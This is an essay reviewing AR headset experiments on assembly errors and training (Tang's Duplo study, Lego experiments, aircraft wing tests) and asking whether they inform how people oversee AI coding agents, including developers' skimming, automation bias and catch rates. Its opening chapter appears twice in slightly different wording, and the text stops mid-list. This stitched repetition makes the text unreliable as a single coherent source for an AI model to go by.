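# Headset instructions for industrial workers and the oversight of AI agents: what the evidence on errors shows and whether it transfers

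## Two jobs: following instructions in a headset and overseeing an AI agent

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real world. Factories, aircraft hangars and repair shops use it to give workers instructions. A worker wears a head-mounted display, a headset or pair of glasses with a built-in display, and sees what to do next while looking at the job. Engineers have built such systems since the early 1990s, and researchers have measured how they affect the number of mistakes people make, how fast people work and how much they remember afterwards.

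An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. For example, a programmer can ask an agent to fix a bug in a program, and it will read the code, edit the files and run the tests. A person, the overseer, is still responsible for the result. The overseer monitors the agent and can stop it, correct it or reject its work.

In both jobs, a person relies on a display during a task with many steps, and the display's designer hopes to reduce errors in the finished product. But a headset is supposed to keep the worker from making errors, while an overseer has to find the errors a machine makes. How much designers of screens for overseers can learn from the headset experiments depends on how much this difference matters.

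### One assembly step in a headset

A headset must determine its own position and what is in front of it to put a graphic in the right place. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality for Satellite Assembly, Integration and Test* (2024) describes the parts that do this in a headset for satellite technicians. A video camera and a depth camera record the workplace so that software can recognise components and work out their positions. Sensors track the wearer's head and eyes. A graphics processor draws the instructions into the wearer's field of view and keeps redrawing them as the head moves, so that an arrow, for example, stays on the bolt it marks.

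*Augmented Assembly* (Kyaw, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built on Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset. The camera sends pictures of the table to a computer, where an object-recognition model detects the parts. The headset draws a box around the part that the current step requires and a red outline where that part should go. If the worker's hand enters the box, a green check mark appears on the part; if the hand goes to a different part, a red cross appears there. In a demonstration with 3D-printed parts, over 25 assembly sequences, the check mark appeared for 96.2 percent of correct picks and the cross for 91.8 percent of wrong ones. The team had not yet run a larger user study.

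A correct pick can still end in a badly placed part. The headset in *Robust 6DoF Pose Tracking Considering Contour and Interior Correspondence Uncertainty* (2025) therefore follows the part in the worker's hands and estimates its pose, meaning its position along three axes and its rotation about three axes. The software needs three things for the comparison:

- where the camera is in the room, which a separate tracking module supplies;
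- where the part is relative to the camera;
- where the part has to end up, which the designer has entered beforehand.

It uses the first two to compute the part's position and orientation in the room, and the third to compute how far the part still has to move and turn. The target appears as a red model with a guiding arrow, and both turn green once the part is within 1 centimetre and 1 degree of the target. The tracking can go wrong when fast movement blurs the camera image or a hand covers most of the part.

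Other systems let the worker decide when a step is finished. Dynamics 365 Guides, a HoloLens application that Microsoft is withdrawing after December 31, 2026, shows each instruction on a floating card with Next and Back buttons. Microsoft tells operators that if their hands are full, they can select Next by turning their head towards the button and holding it there until the button's box fills up. This brings up the next instruction but doesn't show that the worker did the last step properly.

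### Overlays, and text in the corner of the eye

An overlay is a graphic placed on, or pointing at, the thing it refers to. Registration is how accurately the overlay lines up with the real object, and it fails often enough that the instruction card in Guides has a button for correcting it. According to Microsoft's *Get oriented with the Step card as an operator*, the headset can lose tracking, which shifts the graphics out of place, and the worker must then look at a fixed anchor in the workplace again to realign them.

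Tracking is much harder in a large hall than at a workbench. Chinichian and Palm (2026), in *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality*, reviewed the industrial literature and found that tracking is the failure studies report most consistently. They cite a benchmark of commercial tracking software in which Feigl and colleagues measured an average position error of about 17 metres over an area of roughly 1,600 square metres. With an error that large, an arrow may well point at the wrong machine.

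Some headsets avoid the problem because they don't align what they display with the physical objects in view. CIO's *Google Glass takes flight at Boeing* describes a pilot project in which technicians wore Google's smart glasses to assemble wire harnesses, the dense bundles of cable that run through an aircraft. A technician said the number of a wire aloud, and the directions for that wire appeared in the upper right corner of her view. She no longer had to search a PDF file on a laptop with her hands full of cable. She still had to match what she read to the harness in front of her, a step that an overlay would take over. So when a study reports fewer errors "with a headset", it matters a good deal whether the headset showed directions to read or an overlay on the work itself.

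Boeing had begun working with overlays for the same job more than twenty years earlier. Each of its airliners contained about 1,000 wire bundles. Workers assembled each bundle on a 3-by-8-foot pegboard, following markings on plotter paper glued to the surface, according to MIT Technology Review's *Virtual Assembly*. In *Augmented Reality* (1992), Caudell and Mizell proposed replacing the paper with a see-through headset and called the technology "augmented reality". The wearer of their prototype faced a blank pegboard and saw the path of one wire at a time as a bright red line, while a magnetic sensor on the headband tracked the head's position up to fifty times a second. For the next task, fitting the wire ends into a connector, a red line seemed to stick out of the correct hole, and pressing the space bar brought up the next wire. They reported that the graphics lagged behind the head,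 that one eye saw the graphics and the other the real board, and that the picture was so narrow that it was like looking through a cardboard tube. They expected the technology to remove sources of error, but they had only built a demonstration and did not measure errors.

### Help now or skill later

A company can have workers wear a headset every day on the job, or only while they learn the job. Everyday use is called guidance, and it is measured by the error rate (errors per step or per finished task) with the headset on. Use only during learning is called training, and it is measured by retention, which is how well a person performs later without the instructions.

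A system can help people do a task without helping them much to learn it. Projected instructions have known advantages in permanent use, such as faster assembly. In *Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work*, Büttner, Prilla and Röcker (2020) tested whether such a system also works for training, comparing it over several sessions with a personal trainer and a paper manual. They found only small benefits. Once people had properly learned the task, their long-term recall was equally precise whichever way they had learned it.

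*WeldAR* (2026) reports a different result for welding. Novices who had just trained with AR did better in their first unassisted test than those who had trained with video, and they kept up their performance after later switching to video. The two results are compatible because *WeldAR* compared AR with video for teaching a hand skill, whereas Büttner and colleagues compared it with a human trainer and a manual for teaching an assembly sequence. Chinichian and Palm consider the evidence on training fairly mature overall but say long-term data on retention are scarce. A low error rate with the headset on is therefore weak evidence of how well the same worker would do without it.

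### A session with a coding agent

Researchers have studied the overseer's job for a much shorter time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents at work and sorted their oversight into four forms: control set in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. The order partly reflects the interviewers' questions about the time before, during and after a run, but it is still a good way to follow a session. Suppose a developer wants an agent to add a feature to a large existing program.

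A developer begins overseeing the agent before she asks it to do anything. She describes the program and the rules for changing it in a file that the agent reads when it starts work. She can list things the agent must never delete and choose which actions require a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve a single action before the agent takes it. The developers in the study differed widely in how much of this they did. One kept improving his instruction file and considered it his most important asset, while another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the other options. Several felt they had little control over the agent, whatever settings they chose.

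Next she plans the work with the agent. She asks for a design, questions it ("why do you think we need two classes?" was one developer's example) and divides the job into pieces small enough to test one at a time. If the agent keeps misunderstanding, she may write the few most important lines herself and let it write the rest. Judging how much to explain is the hard part. Agents miss things that seem obvious to a programmer, and at some point explaining them takes more effort than the agent saves.

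As the agent runs, it records its steps, its stated reasons and sometimes screenshots. The person overseeing it can read along and interrupt. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely did, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer had found that an agent seldom recovered when corrected partway through a run, so he would stop it, rewrite his request and start again.

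Few people watched because, on production software, the developers mostly handed over small tasks that an agent finished in a few dozen seconds to a minute. With runs that short, they might as well wait for the result. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and Dhanorkar and colleagues note that longer and more complex tasks need separate study. I would not apply the finding to an agent that works alone for hours.

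## Two jobs: following instructions in a headset and overseeing an AI agent

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real world. Factories, aircraft hangars and repair shops use it to give instructions. A worker wears a head-mounted display (a headset or glasses with a built-in display) and sees what to do next while looking at the job. Engineers have built such systems since the early 1990s, and researchers have measured how they affect the number of mistakes people make, how fast they work and how much they remember afterwards.

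An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. For example, a programmer can ask an agent to fix a bug in a program, and it will read the code, edit the files and run the tests by itself. A person, the overseer, is still responsible for the result. The overseer monitors the agent and can stop it, correct it or reject its work.

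In both jobs a person relies on a display during a task with many steps, and the display's designer hopes to reduce errors in the finished product. A headset is supposed to keep the worker from making errors, while an overseer has to find the errors an AI agent makes. Whether designers of oversight screens can learn much from the headset experiments depends on how much that difference matters.

### One assembly step in a headset

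A headset needs data on its own position and on what is in front of it to put a graphic in the right place. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality for Satellite Assembly, Integration and Test* (2024) describes the components that supply this data in a headset for satellite technicians. A video camera and a depth camera record the workplace so that software can recognise parts and work out their positions. Sensors track the wearer's head and eyes. A graphics processor draws the instructions into the wearer's field of view and redraws them as the head moves, which keeps graphics such as an arrow on a bolt in place.

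*Augmented Assembly* (Kyaw, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built on Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset. The camera sends pictures of the table to a computer, where an object-recognition model detects the parts. The headset then draws a box around the part needed for the current step and a red outline where it should go. When the worker's hand enters the box around the right part, a green check mark appears on it. If the hand goes to another part, a red cross appears there. In a demonstration with 3D-printed parts, over 25 assembly sequences, the check mark appeared for 96.2 percent of correct picks and the cross for 91.8 percent of wrong ones. The team had not yet run a larger user study.

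A worker can pick the right part and still place it badly. The headset in *Robust 6DoF Pose Tracking Considering Contour and Interior Correspondence Uncertainty* (2025) tracks the pose of the part in the worker's hands, meaning its position along three axes and its rotation about three axes. The software combines this with the camera's position in the room, which comes from a separate tracking module, to work out the part's pose in the room. It then compares that pose with the target pose, which it has from the start. The headset shows the target as a red model with a guiding arrow, and both turn green once the part is within 1 centimetre and 1 degree of the target. The tracking can go wrong when fast movement blurs the camera image or a hand covers most of the part.

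Other systems let the worker decide when a step is finished. Dynamics 365 Guides, a HoloLens application that Microsoft is withdrawing after December 31, 2026, shows each instruction on a floating card with a Next and a Back button. Microsoft tells operators that if their hands are full, they can turn their head towards the Next button and hold it there until the button's box fills up. This brings up the next instruction but doesn't show that the worker did the last step properly.

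### Overlays, and text in the corner of the eye

An overlay is a graphic that sits on or points at the thing it refers to. Registration is how accurately the overlay lines up with the real object. It fails often enough that the instruction card in Guides has a button for correcting it. According to Microsoft's *Get oriented with the Step card as an operator*, the headset can lose tracking, which shifts the graphics out of place until the worker realigns them by looking again at a fixed anchor in the workplace.

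Tracking a device's position is much harder in a large hall than at a workbench. Chinichian and Palm (2026) reviewed the industrial literature in *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* and found that tracking is the failure studies report most consistently. They cite a benchmark of commercial tracking software in which Feigl and colleagues measured an average position error of about 17 metres over an area of roughly 1,600 square metres. With an error that large, an arrow in the headset may well point at the wrong machine.

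Some headsets avoid the problem because they don't register images to the physical work. CIO's *Google Glass takes flight at Boeing* describes a pilot project in which technicians wore Google's smart glasses to assemble wire harnesses, the dense bundles of cable that run through an aircraft. A technician could say a wire's number aloud and see the directions for it in the upper right corner of her view, instead of searching a PDF file on a laptop. She still had to match the directions to the harness in front of her, which an overlay would have done for her. So when a study reports fewer errors "with a headset", it matters a good deal whether the headset overlaid directions on the work or only showed them in a corner of the view.

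Boeing had started with overlays on the same job more than twenty years earlier. Each plane needed about 1,000 wire bundles, and MIT Technology Review's *Virtual Assembly* describes workers assembling them on 3-by-8-foot pegboards by following markings on plotter paper glued to the surface. Caudell and Mizell's *Augmented Reality* (1992) proposed replacing the paper with a see-through headset and called the technology "augmented reality". In their prototype, the wearer faced a blank pegboard and saw the path of one wire at a time as a bright red line, while a magnetic sensor on the headband tracked the head's position up to fifty times a second. For the next task, fitting the wire ends into a connector, a red line seemed to stick out of the correct hole, and pressing the space bar brought up the next wire. Caudell and Mizell reported that the graphics lagged behind the head, that one eye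 saw the graphics while the other saw the real board, and that the picture was so narrow it was like looking through a cardboard tube. They expected the technology to remove sources of error, but they had only built a demonstration and did not measure errors.

### Help now or skill later

Workers can wear a headset for everyday work or only while they learn the job. The first use is guidance, measured by the error rate (errors per step or per finished task) with the headset on. The second is training, measured by retention, which is how well a person performs later without the instructions.

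A system can do well on one of these and poorly on the other. Projected instructions have known advantages in permanent use, such as faster assembly. In *Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work*, Büttner, Prilla and Röcker (2020) asked whether the same kind of system also worked for training. They compared it over several sessions with a personal trainer and with a paper manual, and found only small benefits. Once people had properly learned the task, they recalled it with the same long-term precision whichever way they had learned it.

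In *WeldAR* (2026), by contrast, novices who had just trained with AR did better in their first unassisted welding test than those who had trained with video, and they kept up their performance after a later switch to video. The two results are compatible because welding is a hand skill and *WeldAR* compared AR with video, whereas Büttner and colleagues used an assembly task and compared AR with a human trainer and a manual. Chinichian and Palm count the effectiveness of AR training among the better-established findings, but they say long-term data on retention are scarce. A low error rate with the headset on is therefore weak evidence of what the same worker could do without it.

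### A session with a coding agent

Research on how people oversee agents in practice is much newer. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the three researchers also work. They sorted the developers' oversight into four forms: control set in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. This order partly reflects the interview questions, which covered the time before, during and after a run, but it is a good way to follow a session. Suppose a developer wants an agent to add a feature to a large existing program.

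Before giving the agent a task, the developer describes the program and the rules for changing it in a file that the agent reads as part of its instructions. She can also list things the agent must never delete and choose which actions require a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve a single action before the agent takes it. The developers in the study differed widely in how much they set up. One kept improving his instruction file and considered it his most important asset, while another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the other options. Several felt they had little control over how the agent actually worked.

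Next she plans the work with the agent. She asks for a design, questions it (one developer's example was "why do you think we need two classes?") and splits the job into pieces small enough to test one at a time. If the agent keeps misunderstanding, she may write the few central lines herself and let it fill in the rest. Judging how much to explain is the hard part, because agents miss things that seem obvious to a programmer, but at some point explaining them takes more effort than the agent saves.

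Then the agent runs and records its steps, its stated reasons and sometimes screenshots in a trace. She could read the trace during the run and interrupt, but Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely did, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer had found that correcting an agent partway through a run did not get it back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite his request and start again.

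Few people watched, probably because there was little to watch. On production software, the developers mostly handed over small tasks, which one of them said an agent typically finished within "a few dozen seconds to a minute". The interviews date from July and August 2025, and the researchers want separate studies of longer and more complex tasks. The finding may not hold for an agent that works alone for hours.

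The developers discussed review afterwards more than the other three forms of oversight. Our developer opens a list of the changed lines and goes through it file by file. One participant read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" when she only needed a demonstration. Reading is slow because there is a lot of code and the reviewer did not write it. If the reviewer finds a fault and sends the work back, she has to review everything again, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code too.

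Developers therefore take shortcuts. They skim, or they read the plan and assume that the agent followed it. They accept code that passes its tests, although tests can miss a silent defect, a fault in finished work that the available checks do not reveal. They also tend to trust the agent when the work is unfamiliar, which Dhanorkar and colleagues regard as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself. One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. He said he had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". The study is based on interviews and has no count of the faults that developers found or missed, so it cannot show whether his code was sound.

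### Counting what a reviewer finds

The best-known headset result is an 82 percent cut in the errors people made while building with toy blocks in an experiment. A reviewer's work calls for different measures: the catch rate, which is the share of real faults the reviewer detects, and false alarms, which are correct actions or results the reviewer rejects. A reviewer's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are faulty before review.

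As errors become rarer, a larger share of a checker's alarms are false, even if the checker stays equally accurate. The system of Kyaw and colleagues, in which the machine reviews the person, illustrates this. It marked 91.8 percent of wrong picks with a red cross. If every correct pick without a green check mark also got a red cross, its false alarm rate was 3.8 percent. With 100 wrong picks in 1,000, the system would flag about 92 of the wrong picks and 34 of the 900 correct ones, so 73 percent of its crosses would mark a real mistake. If the worker improved until only 10 picks in 1,000 were wrong, it would flag about 9 of those and 38 of the 990 correct ones, so about four out of five crosses would be false.

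The same arithmetic applies to a person who reviews an agent's work. As the agent gets better, a larger share of the reviewer's objections will be mistaken, and a reviewer who notices this has a reason to object less. If 10 in 1,000 items are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99 percent of the time but has a catch rate of zero. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how many faults a reviewer catches. To measure a catch rate, an experimenter has to know where the faults are, and the surest way is to plant them.

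That requirement points to a harder difference between the two jobs. The assembly systems can draw a red outline in the right place because an engineer has already worked out where the part belongs. An overseer seldom has a complete answer to check against, and if she did, she would have little need for the agent. She has her request, the plan she agreed with the agent and whatever tests exist, and each of these may leave out the thing that went wrong. The headset experiments measure how well people carry out correct instructions written by someone else. It is an open question how much their findings help a person who has to judge whether an agent's work is right.

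## Block assembly: where the 82 percent figure comes from and what later reviews found

The 82 percent figure comes from an experiment for a master's thesis at Michigan State University, in which students built a model out of Duplo, Lego's large bricks for small children. It first appeared in a two-page paper, *Experimental evaluation of augmented reality in object assembly task* (Tang, Owen and colleagues, 2002). A longer paper followed, *Comparative effectiveness of augmented reality in object assembly* (Tang, Owen and colleagues, 2003), which has 533 citations in the Scopus database. Both abstracts give the percentage but not the counts behind it. The counts are in Tang's thesis (2001), which has the same title as the longer paper.

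### The Duplo experiment

The participants were 75 students who volunteered for course credit, and none of them had used AR before. The model took 56 steps. In each step the student had to pick a brick of the right colour and size out of an unsorted bin and press it onto the model in the right place, facing the right way. Tang assigned the students at random to four groups of 18 or 19, and each group got its instructions, which were pictures without words, in a different form:

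- a printed manual with one step per page;
- a 15-inch laptop screen next to the work;
- a see-through headset that showed the pictures on what looked like a screen floating in front of the wearer, with no registration to the bricks;
- the same headset with head tracking, which drew each brick in 3D at the spot where it belonged.

All 75 students wore the headset, including those who read from paper, and all of them first spent 8 to 12 minutes calibrating it. The headset dims the view and narrows it to about 28 degrees, and Tang wanted this handicap to be the same for everyone. This is a sound way to isolate the effect of the instructions, but factory workers don't read paper manuals through a headset. The experiment therefore measures what an overlay adds for someone already wearing a headset, and it probably makes AR look better against paper than it would in a factory.

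Tang counted an error when a brick was missing, extra, in the wrong place, turned the wrong way, or the wrong colour or size. Tang called an error dependent if it followed from an earlier one (the later papers call these cumulative) and independent if it was isolated. The table gives the averages per student from Tang's thesis.

| Instructions | Independent errors | Dependent errors | All errors | Time in seconds |
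|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed manual | 2.16 | 7.21 | 9.37 | 864 |
| Laptop screen | 2.28 | 6.17 | 8.44 | 686 |
| Headset without registration | 2.39 | 7.11 | 9.50 | 668 |
| Registered overlay | 1.42 | 0.21 | 1.63 | 651 |

The three groups without an overlay made 9.1 errors on average, and the overlay group's 1.63 is 82 percent less than that. The reduction is about the same against single groups (83 percent against paper, 81 against the laptop), but the statistical support varies. A difference as large as the one from paper would arise by chance about 2.5 percent of the time (p = 0.025). For the headset without registration p was 0.012, and for the laptop it was 0.073, above Tang's threshold of 0.05. Tang still concluded that the overlay had outperformed all three.

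The headset alone didn't reduce errors. Students who saw the floating pictures made as many as those who used paper, and they complained that the pictures and the bricks got in each other's way. The floating screen seemed to be four feet away while the bench was about a foot and a half from their eyes, so some found it hard to focus, and some looked up at a blank wall to read the instructions. The reduction in errors came from registration, the alignment of the pictures with the bricks, so the 82 percent figure doesn't apply to smart glasses that show directions in a corner of the view.

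The result for speed was almost the reverse, since most of the time saved didn't require an overlay. The overlay group finished 213 seconds sooner than the paper group, but the headset without registration saved 196 seconds and the laptop saved 178.

### Why cumulative errors fell most

Without an overlay, students each made about 2.3 independent errors and 6.8 dependent errors that followed from them, or about three dependent errors for every independent one. With the overlay, they made about one dependent error for every seven independent ones. Dependent errors fell by 97 percent, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total reduction in errors. Independent errors fell by 38 percent, but chance could easily explain that drop (p = 0.41).

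The students with pictures commonly found the right position by counting the bumps from the edge of the base plate. Tang suggests that people also go by the bricks already in place. If one of those is a bump too far to the left, the next brick will be too. The overlay marked the position of each new brick directly, so a student who had misplaced one brick could still place the next one correctly.

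The 82 percent figure therefore depends on how closely linked the steps of this particular model were. In a job of 56 unconnected steps, the same overlay might have produced only the 38 percent figure, which an experiment of this size could not have distinguished from no effect.

Tang offers two more explanations for the overlay's advantage. Students did not have to keep switching their attention between the instructions and the bricks, and they did not have to mentally rotate a picture to match their view of the model. The experiment can't separate the two. If rotating pictures was the hard part, students who scored well on the experiment's mental rotation test should have made fewer errors with the pictures. Across the three picture groups combined, they made somewhat fewer independent errors (a correlation of -0.29), but the link with total errors was not significant. On a standard workload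 questionnaire, the overlay group's ratings came to 10.0 out of 20 and the paper group's to 13.3, which fits either explanation.

However, the thesis also reports that students with the overlay went back to correct an earlier mistake much less often than the others. Tang attributed this to attention tunnelling, in which a cue draws attention to one area and away from the rest. The effect was known from military pilots, who looked at symbols projected in front of them and scanned the outside scene less. Tang also cites work by Yeh and colleagues in which cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

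The evidence for this finding is weak because Tang gives no count of corrections and the overlay group had far fewer mistakes to correct. With better evidence, it would be the thesis's most relevant finding for overseeing an agent. Chinichian and Palm call attention tunnelling an underappreciated risk of industrial AR, but the studies they cite for it are about drivers using windscreen displays.

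### Finding the part and joining it

An assembly step consists of finding the right part and then joining it to the rest. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Influences of Augmented Reality Assistance on Performance and Cognitive Loads*, measured the two separately in three experiments with students and Lego bricks. Participants watched live video of their own hands on a monitor instead of wearing headsets, and software drew the overlays onto the video. The comparison group looked at the same monitor but read the instructions in its top right corner. The results therefore show the effect of overlays without a headset's weight, narrow view and tracking problems.

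In the first experiment, 47 students built a figure from nine bricks. Those with the overlay made 0.29 mistakes on average, and those without it made 1.78. The 84 percent reduction is close to Tang's figure, although the students without the overlay made far fewer mistakes than their counterparts in Tang's study. The overlay reduced mistakes in choosing a brick from 0.83 to 0.08 and mistakes in joining it from 0.96 to 0.21. The overlay group was also 18 percent faster.

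The second experiment tested only how well students could find parts. Eighty-nine students picked small grey pieces out of a box 16 times. In the harder version, where each piece had three lookalikes, highlighting the right piece cut the time they took to decide from 117 seconds to 23 and their mistakes from 3.27 to 0.17. The highlight helped almost as much in the easier version, where each piece had one lookalike. Students also reached for the highlighted piece a little faster, perhaps because they were surer of their choice.

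In the third experiment, the same students joined bricks, and the overlay's benefit depended on the figure. When all the bricks extended in one direction, students made hardly any mistakes with or without the overlay (0.17 and 0.20). When the figure branched out in several directions and some bricks lacked full support, the overlay cut the time needed to understand the step from 52 seconds to 32 and the mistakes from 1.00 to 0.17. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that AR made placing the bricks slower, but the differences were under three seconds and could easily be due to chance.

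An overlay therefore helps people find parts and work out where they go, but it doesn't help them handle the parts. Highlighting the right part nearly always helps because it replaces a search. Showing where the part goes helps when the position is hard to work out from the picture. The pattern also appears in maintenance work. In *A Neurophysiological Evaluation of Cognitive Load during Augmented Reality Interactions*, people took just over 13 minutes on the easy task with either AR or paper, but the demanding task took 24.5 minutes with AR and 28.8 with paper. In aircraft maintenance, Zhu, Yi and Li (2025) found in *Augmented Reality at Work* that AR had the greatest advantage over a phone when the information depended on the physical location.

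### Reviews of work done with AR

Belsito, Franciosi and Di Pasquale (2024), in *The Impact of Augmented Reality Devices on Operator Performance in Manufacturing Contexts*, collected 55 studies, nearly all published between 2011 and 2021. For each kind of device, they tallied whether people did better, worse or the same compared with traditional instructions (paper or digital manuals). Errors fell with headsets, projectors, tablets and monitors, but smartphones made no difference, so the paper overstates its results when it concludes that errors fell with every kind of AR device.

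Headsets were the only device with which people took longer, which Belsito and colleagues put down to unfamiliarity. In eight of the comparisons between a headset and traditional instructions, people had little or no experience of AR. With the headset, they made fewer errors in six of these comparisons and more in one, and they took longer in six and less time in one. People with more experience of AR were not slower, but only three comparisons support that. *Potential of digital technologies in counteracting long-standing deficits in hemodialysis machine training* summarises a typical experiment by Werrlich and colleagues, in which 30 people learned an assembly task. The paper group was significantly faster, and the HoloLens group made significantly fewer errors.

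A tally of this kind gives a study of ten people the same weight as a study of a hundred, and it leaves out the size of the effects. A meta-analysis accounts for both by combining the measured effects into a weighted average. Kaufmann (2021) carried out three in *Understanding the potential of Augmented Reality in manufacturing processes*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Compared with classical instructions, AR reduced time (a small effect), errors (a medium effect) and mental load (a small to medium effect).

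By convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from each other. With an effect of that size, the average person with AR makes fewer errors than about 69 percent of the people without it. Tang's result, the most famous in the field, can be put on roughly the same scale. The students' error counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 8 errors (calculated from the standard errors in the thesis). The overlay group made 7.7 fewer errors than the paper group, a difference of a little under one standard deviation. That is about twice the average effect, though the 82 percent figure makes it sound larger.

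### Reviews of training

The figure people quote for training, about 0.6 standard deviations, comes from *A meta-analysis of augmented reality programs for education and training* (Howard and Davis, 2023), which drew on more than 250 studies. Chinichian and Palm, who work for an AR company, cite it as evidence for industrial AR, along with separate figures for practical procedures (0.73) and factual knowledge (0.62).

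It is doubtful that the figure applies to a factory worker in a headset. Howard and Davis pooled studies of education and training, and they found larger effects in younger participants. To their surprise, programs had significantly smaller effects on headsets than on other devices such as phones and tablets. Both findings suggest a smaller effect for an adult worker using a headset.

A review restricted to manual assembly is less encouraging. *Effects of Augmented Reality-, Virtual Reality-, and Mixed Reality–Based Training* (Daling and Schlittmeier, 2022) compared such training with traditional methods. Daling's later dissertation, *Gear it up! Human Potential in Manual Assembly* (2024), summarizes the review's result as mostly comparable performance, with no consistent advantage for AR or virtual reality. The dissertation also reports an experiment in which people trained with AR, virtual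 reality or a video assembled about equally well afterwards, in both the short and long term. This agrees with the small benefits that Büttner and colleagues found for projected instructions.

Medicine is a middle case, since the learners are adults but the skills are not assembly. *The effectiveness of augmented reality/mixed reality in medical education* pooled 29 publications and found a failure rate 8 percentage points lower than with traditional teaching and slightly faster performance. Knowledge did not improve significantly. For assembly training, I would give Daling and Schlittmeier's result more weight than the 0.6, because it comes from assembly tasks.

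### A Lego car built faster and with more mistakes

In one experiment, the overlay made errors more common. Pietschmann, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Performance and Human Factors through Visual Guidance*, had 29 people build a Lego car in 63 steps, as fast as they could. Everyone wore a HoloLens 2 and saw a virtual screen with instructions based on Lego's official manual. Nine saw only this screen. Ten also saw arrows pointing to the next part and a hologram of the part in its final position. The other ten had the same guidance, but the headset switched off the graphics when a hand came within 10 centimetres of them, to keep them from blocking the view.

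People with permanent guidance finished only 2 percent sooner than the group with the screen alone. Those whose guidance switched off automatically finished 31 percent sooner, or about four minutes, but made an average of 2.4 mistakes, compared with 0.5 in the screen group. The group with permanent guidance also made significantly more mistakes than the screen group.

Pietschmann and colleagues consider three causes. Some participants said the holograms hid the spot where the part had to go. That can't be the main reason, since people still made many mistakes when the holograms switched off in time to leave the spot visible. The holograms may also have been out of place by about half a centimetre. An error of that size can point to the wrong bump on a Lego brick, where the bumps are 8 millimetres apart, but would matter much less on a Duplo brick, where they are 16 millimetres apart. The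 researchers doubt this explanation too, because they noticed no misalignment when they checked the equipment and the mistakes followed no pattern.

They favour the explanation that the guidance made the task so easy that people thought too little about it. People with only the screen had to interpret each picture and compare it with the car. Those with holograms increasingly relied on them and stopped looking at the instruction screen, and some put a part in the wrong place without checking. If this explanation is right, the overlay removed a check along with the effort, which is also the worry when developers approve an agent's code because it looks plausible. It remains a hypothesis, because the experiment did not measure how deeply anyone processed the instructions, and the questionnaire on mental load showed no significant difference between the groups.

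People using overlays had similar error rates in the two experiments. Tang's overlay group made errors in 2.9 percent of the steps, and Pietschmann and colleagues' fastest group, which also used an overlay, made 2.4 mistakes in 63 steps, or 3.8 percent. The larger difference was among people without overlays, whose error rates were about 16 percent in Tang's Duplo experiment and 0.8 percent with Pietschmann's Lego car. The two teams may have counted errors differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Overlays seem to bring people to a few errors per hundred steps, so whether they reduce errors depends on how well people would do with ordinary instructions.

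### Small samples, toy bricks and missing studies

Most of these experiments are small. Pietschmann and colleagues had nine or ten people per group, a number they chose because an earlier study had found large effects. In groups that small, one or two careless builders can noticeably shift the average. The effects detected in small experiments also tend to be overestimates, because only large differences reach statistical significance. Chinichian and Palm acknowledge that estimates of AR's benefits come mainly from small laboratory studies.

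Toy bricks are convenient because any student can join them and a researcher can check every step. They also suit overlays unusually well, because a brick fits almost anywhere on the plate and is easy to misplace without noticing, while many industrial parts fit in only one position. But bricks leave out much of what goes wrong in real assembly, such as loose screws, and Yang and colleagues themselves note that real parts are harder to fasten. Belsito and colleagues reviewed 55 studies, 33 of them done in a laboratory, and found too little research on machinery that gets in the way or on wearing a headset for a whole shift. Morales Méndez and del Cerro Velázquez (2024), in *Impact of Augmented Reality on Assistance and Training in Industry 4.0*, also conclude that AR is effective but describe research in real industrial settings as limited.

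The brick builders had also never seen their model before. A worker who has assembled the same pump 500 times rarely needs the manual, so an overlay can't save them much reading. The experiments apply better to new staff, rare jobs and products that change often.

The comparison with paper is another weak point, because a company considering headsets could instead put a good set of pictures on a screen, which costs less. Tang's result missed significance in the comparison with a screen, and with the Lego car, pictures on a virtual screen led to fewer mistakes than the overlay. Buchner and Kerres report a related criticism of the literature on AR in education, that the case for AR there rests on methodologically problematic comparisons between media. If one group gets a new AR lesson and the other an old textbook, the lessons usually differ in more than the display, and the novelty of the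 headset may briefly add to the effect.

A small study that finds no benefit from AR is less likely to be published than one that finds a large benefit, and this publication bias raises the average effect in the literature. Tallies of published studies, such as that of Belsito and colleagues, can't correct for it. The true average effect on errors is therefore probably smaller than the medium effect Kaufmann reported. I still expect a registered overlay to reduce errors when people build something complicated for the first time from instructions that are hard to follow, because Tang found a large reduction under those conditions, and so did Yang and colleagues with different equipment.

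## Aircraft and spacecraft assembly: controlled tests and company figures

Iowa State University and Boeing designed a test closer to factory work than building with toy bricks. Participants build a mock aircraft wing out of wooden parts, joining them with bolts, nuts and washers and adding the wires. They do everything by hand, so skill with tools gives no advantage. In *Fusing Self-Reported and Sensor Data from Mixed-Reality Training*, Richardson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) divided the job into 46 steps. The hardest was a complicated rotation of one part to fit it into place.

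### Four ways to build a mock wing

Hoover, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Augmented Reality Assembly Instructions Delivered via Microsoft HoloLens*, compared four ways of giving people the instructions:

- pages of text and pictures on a fixed touch screen;
- the same pages on a tablet that people could roll around the work area;
- AR on a tablet, which drew overlays onto the live picture from its camera;
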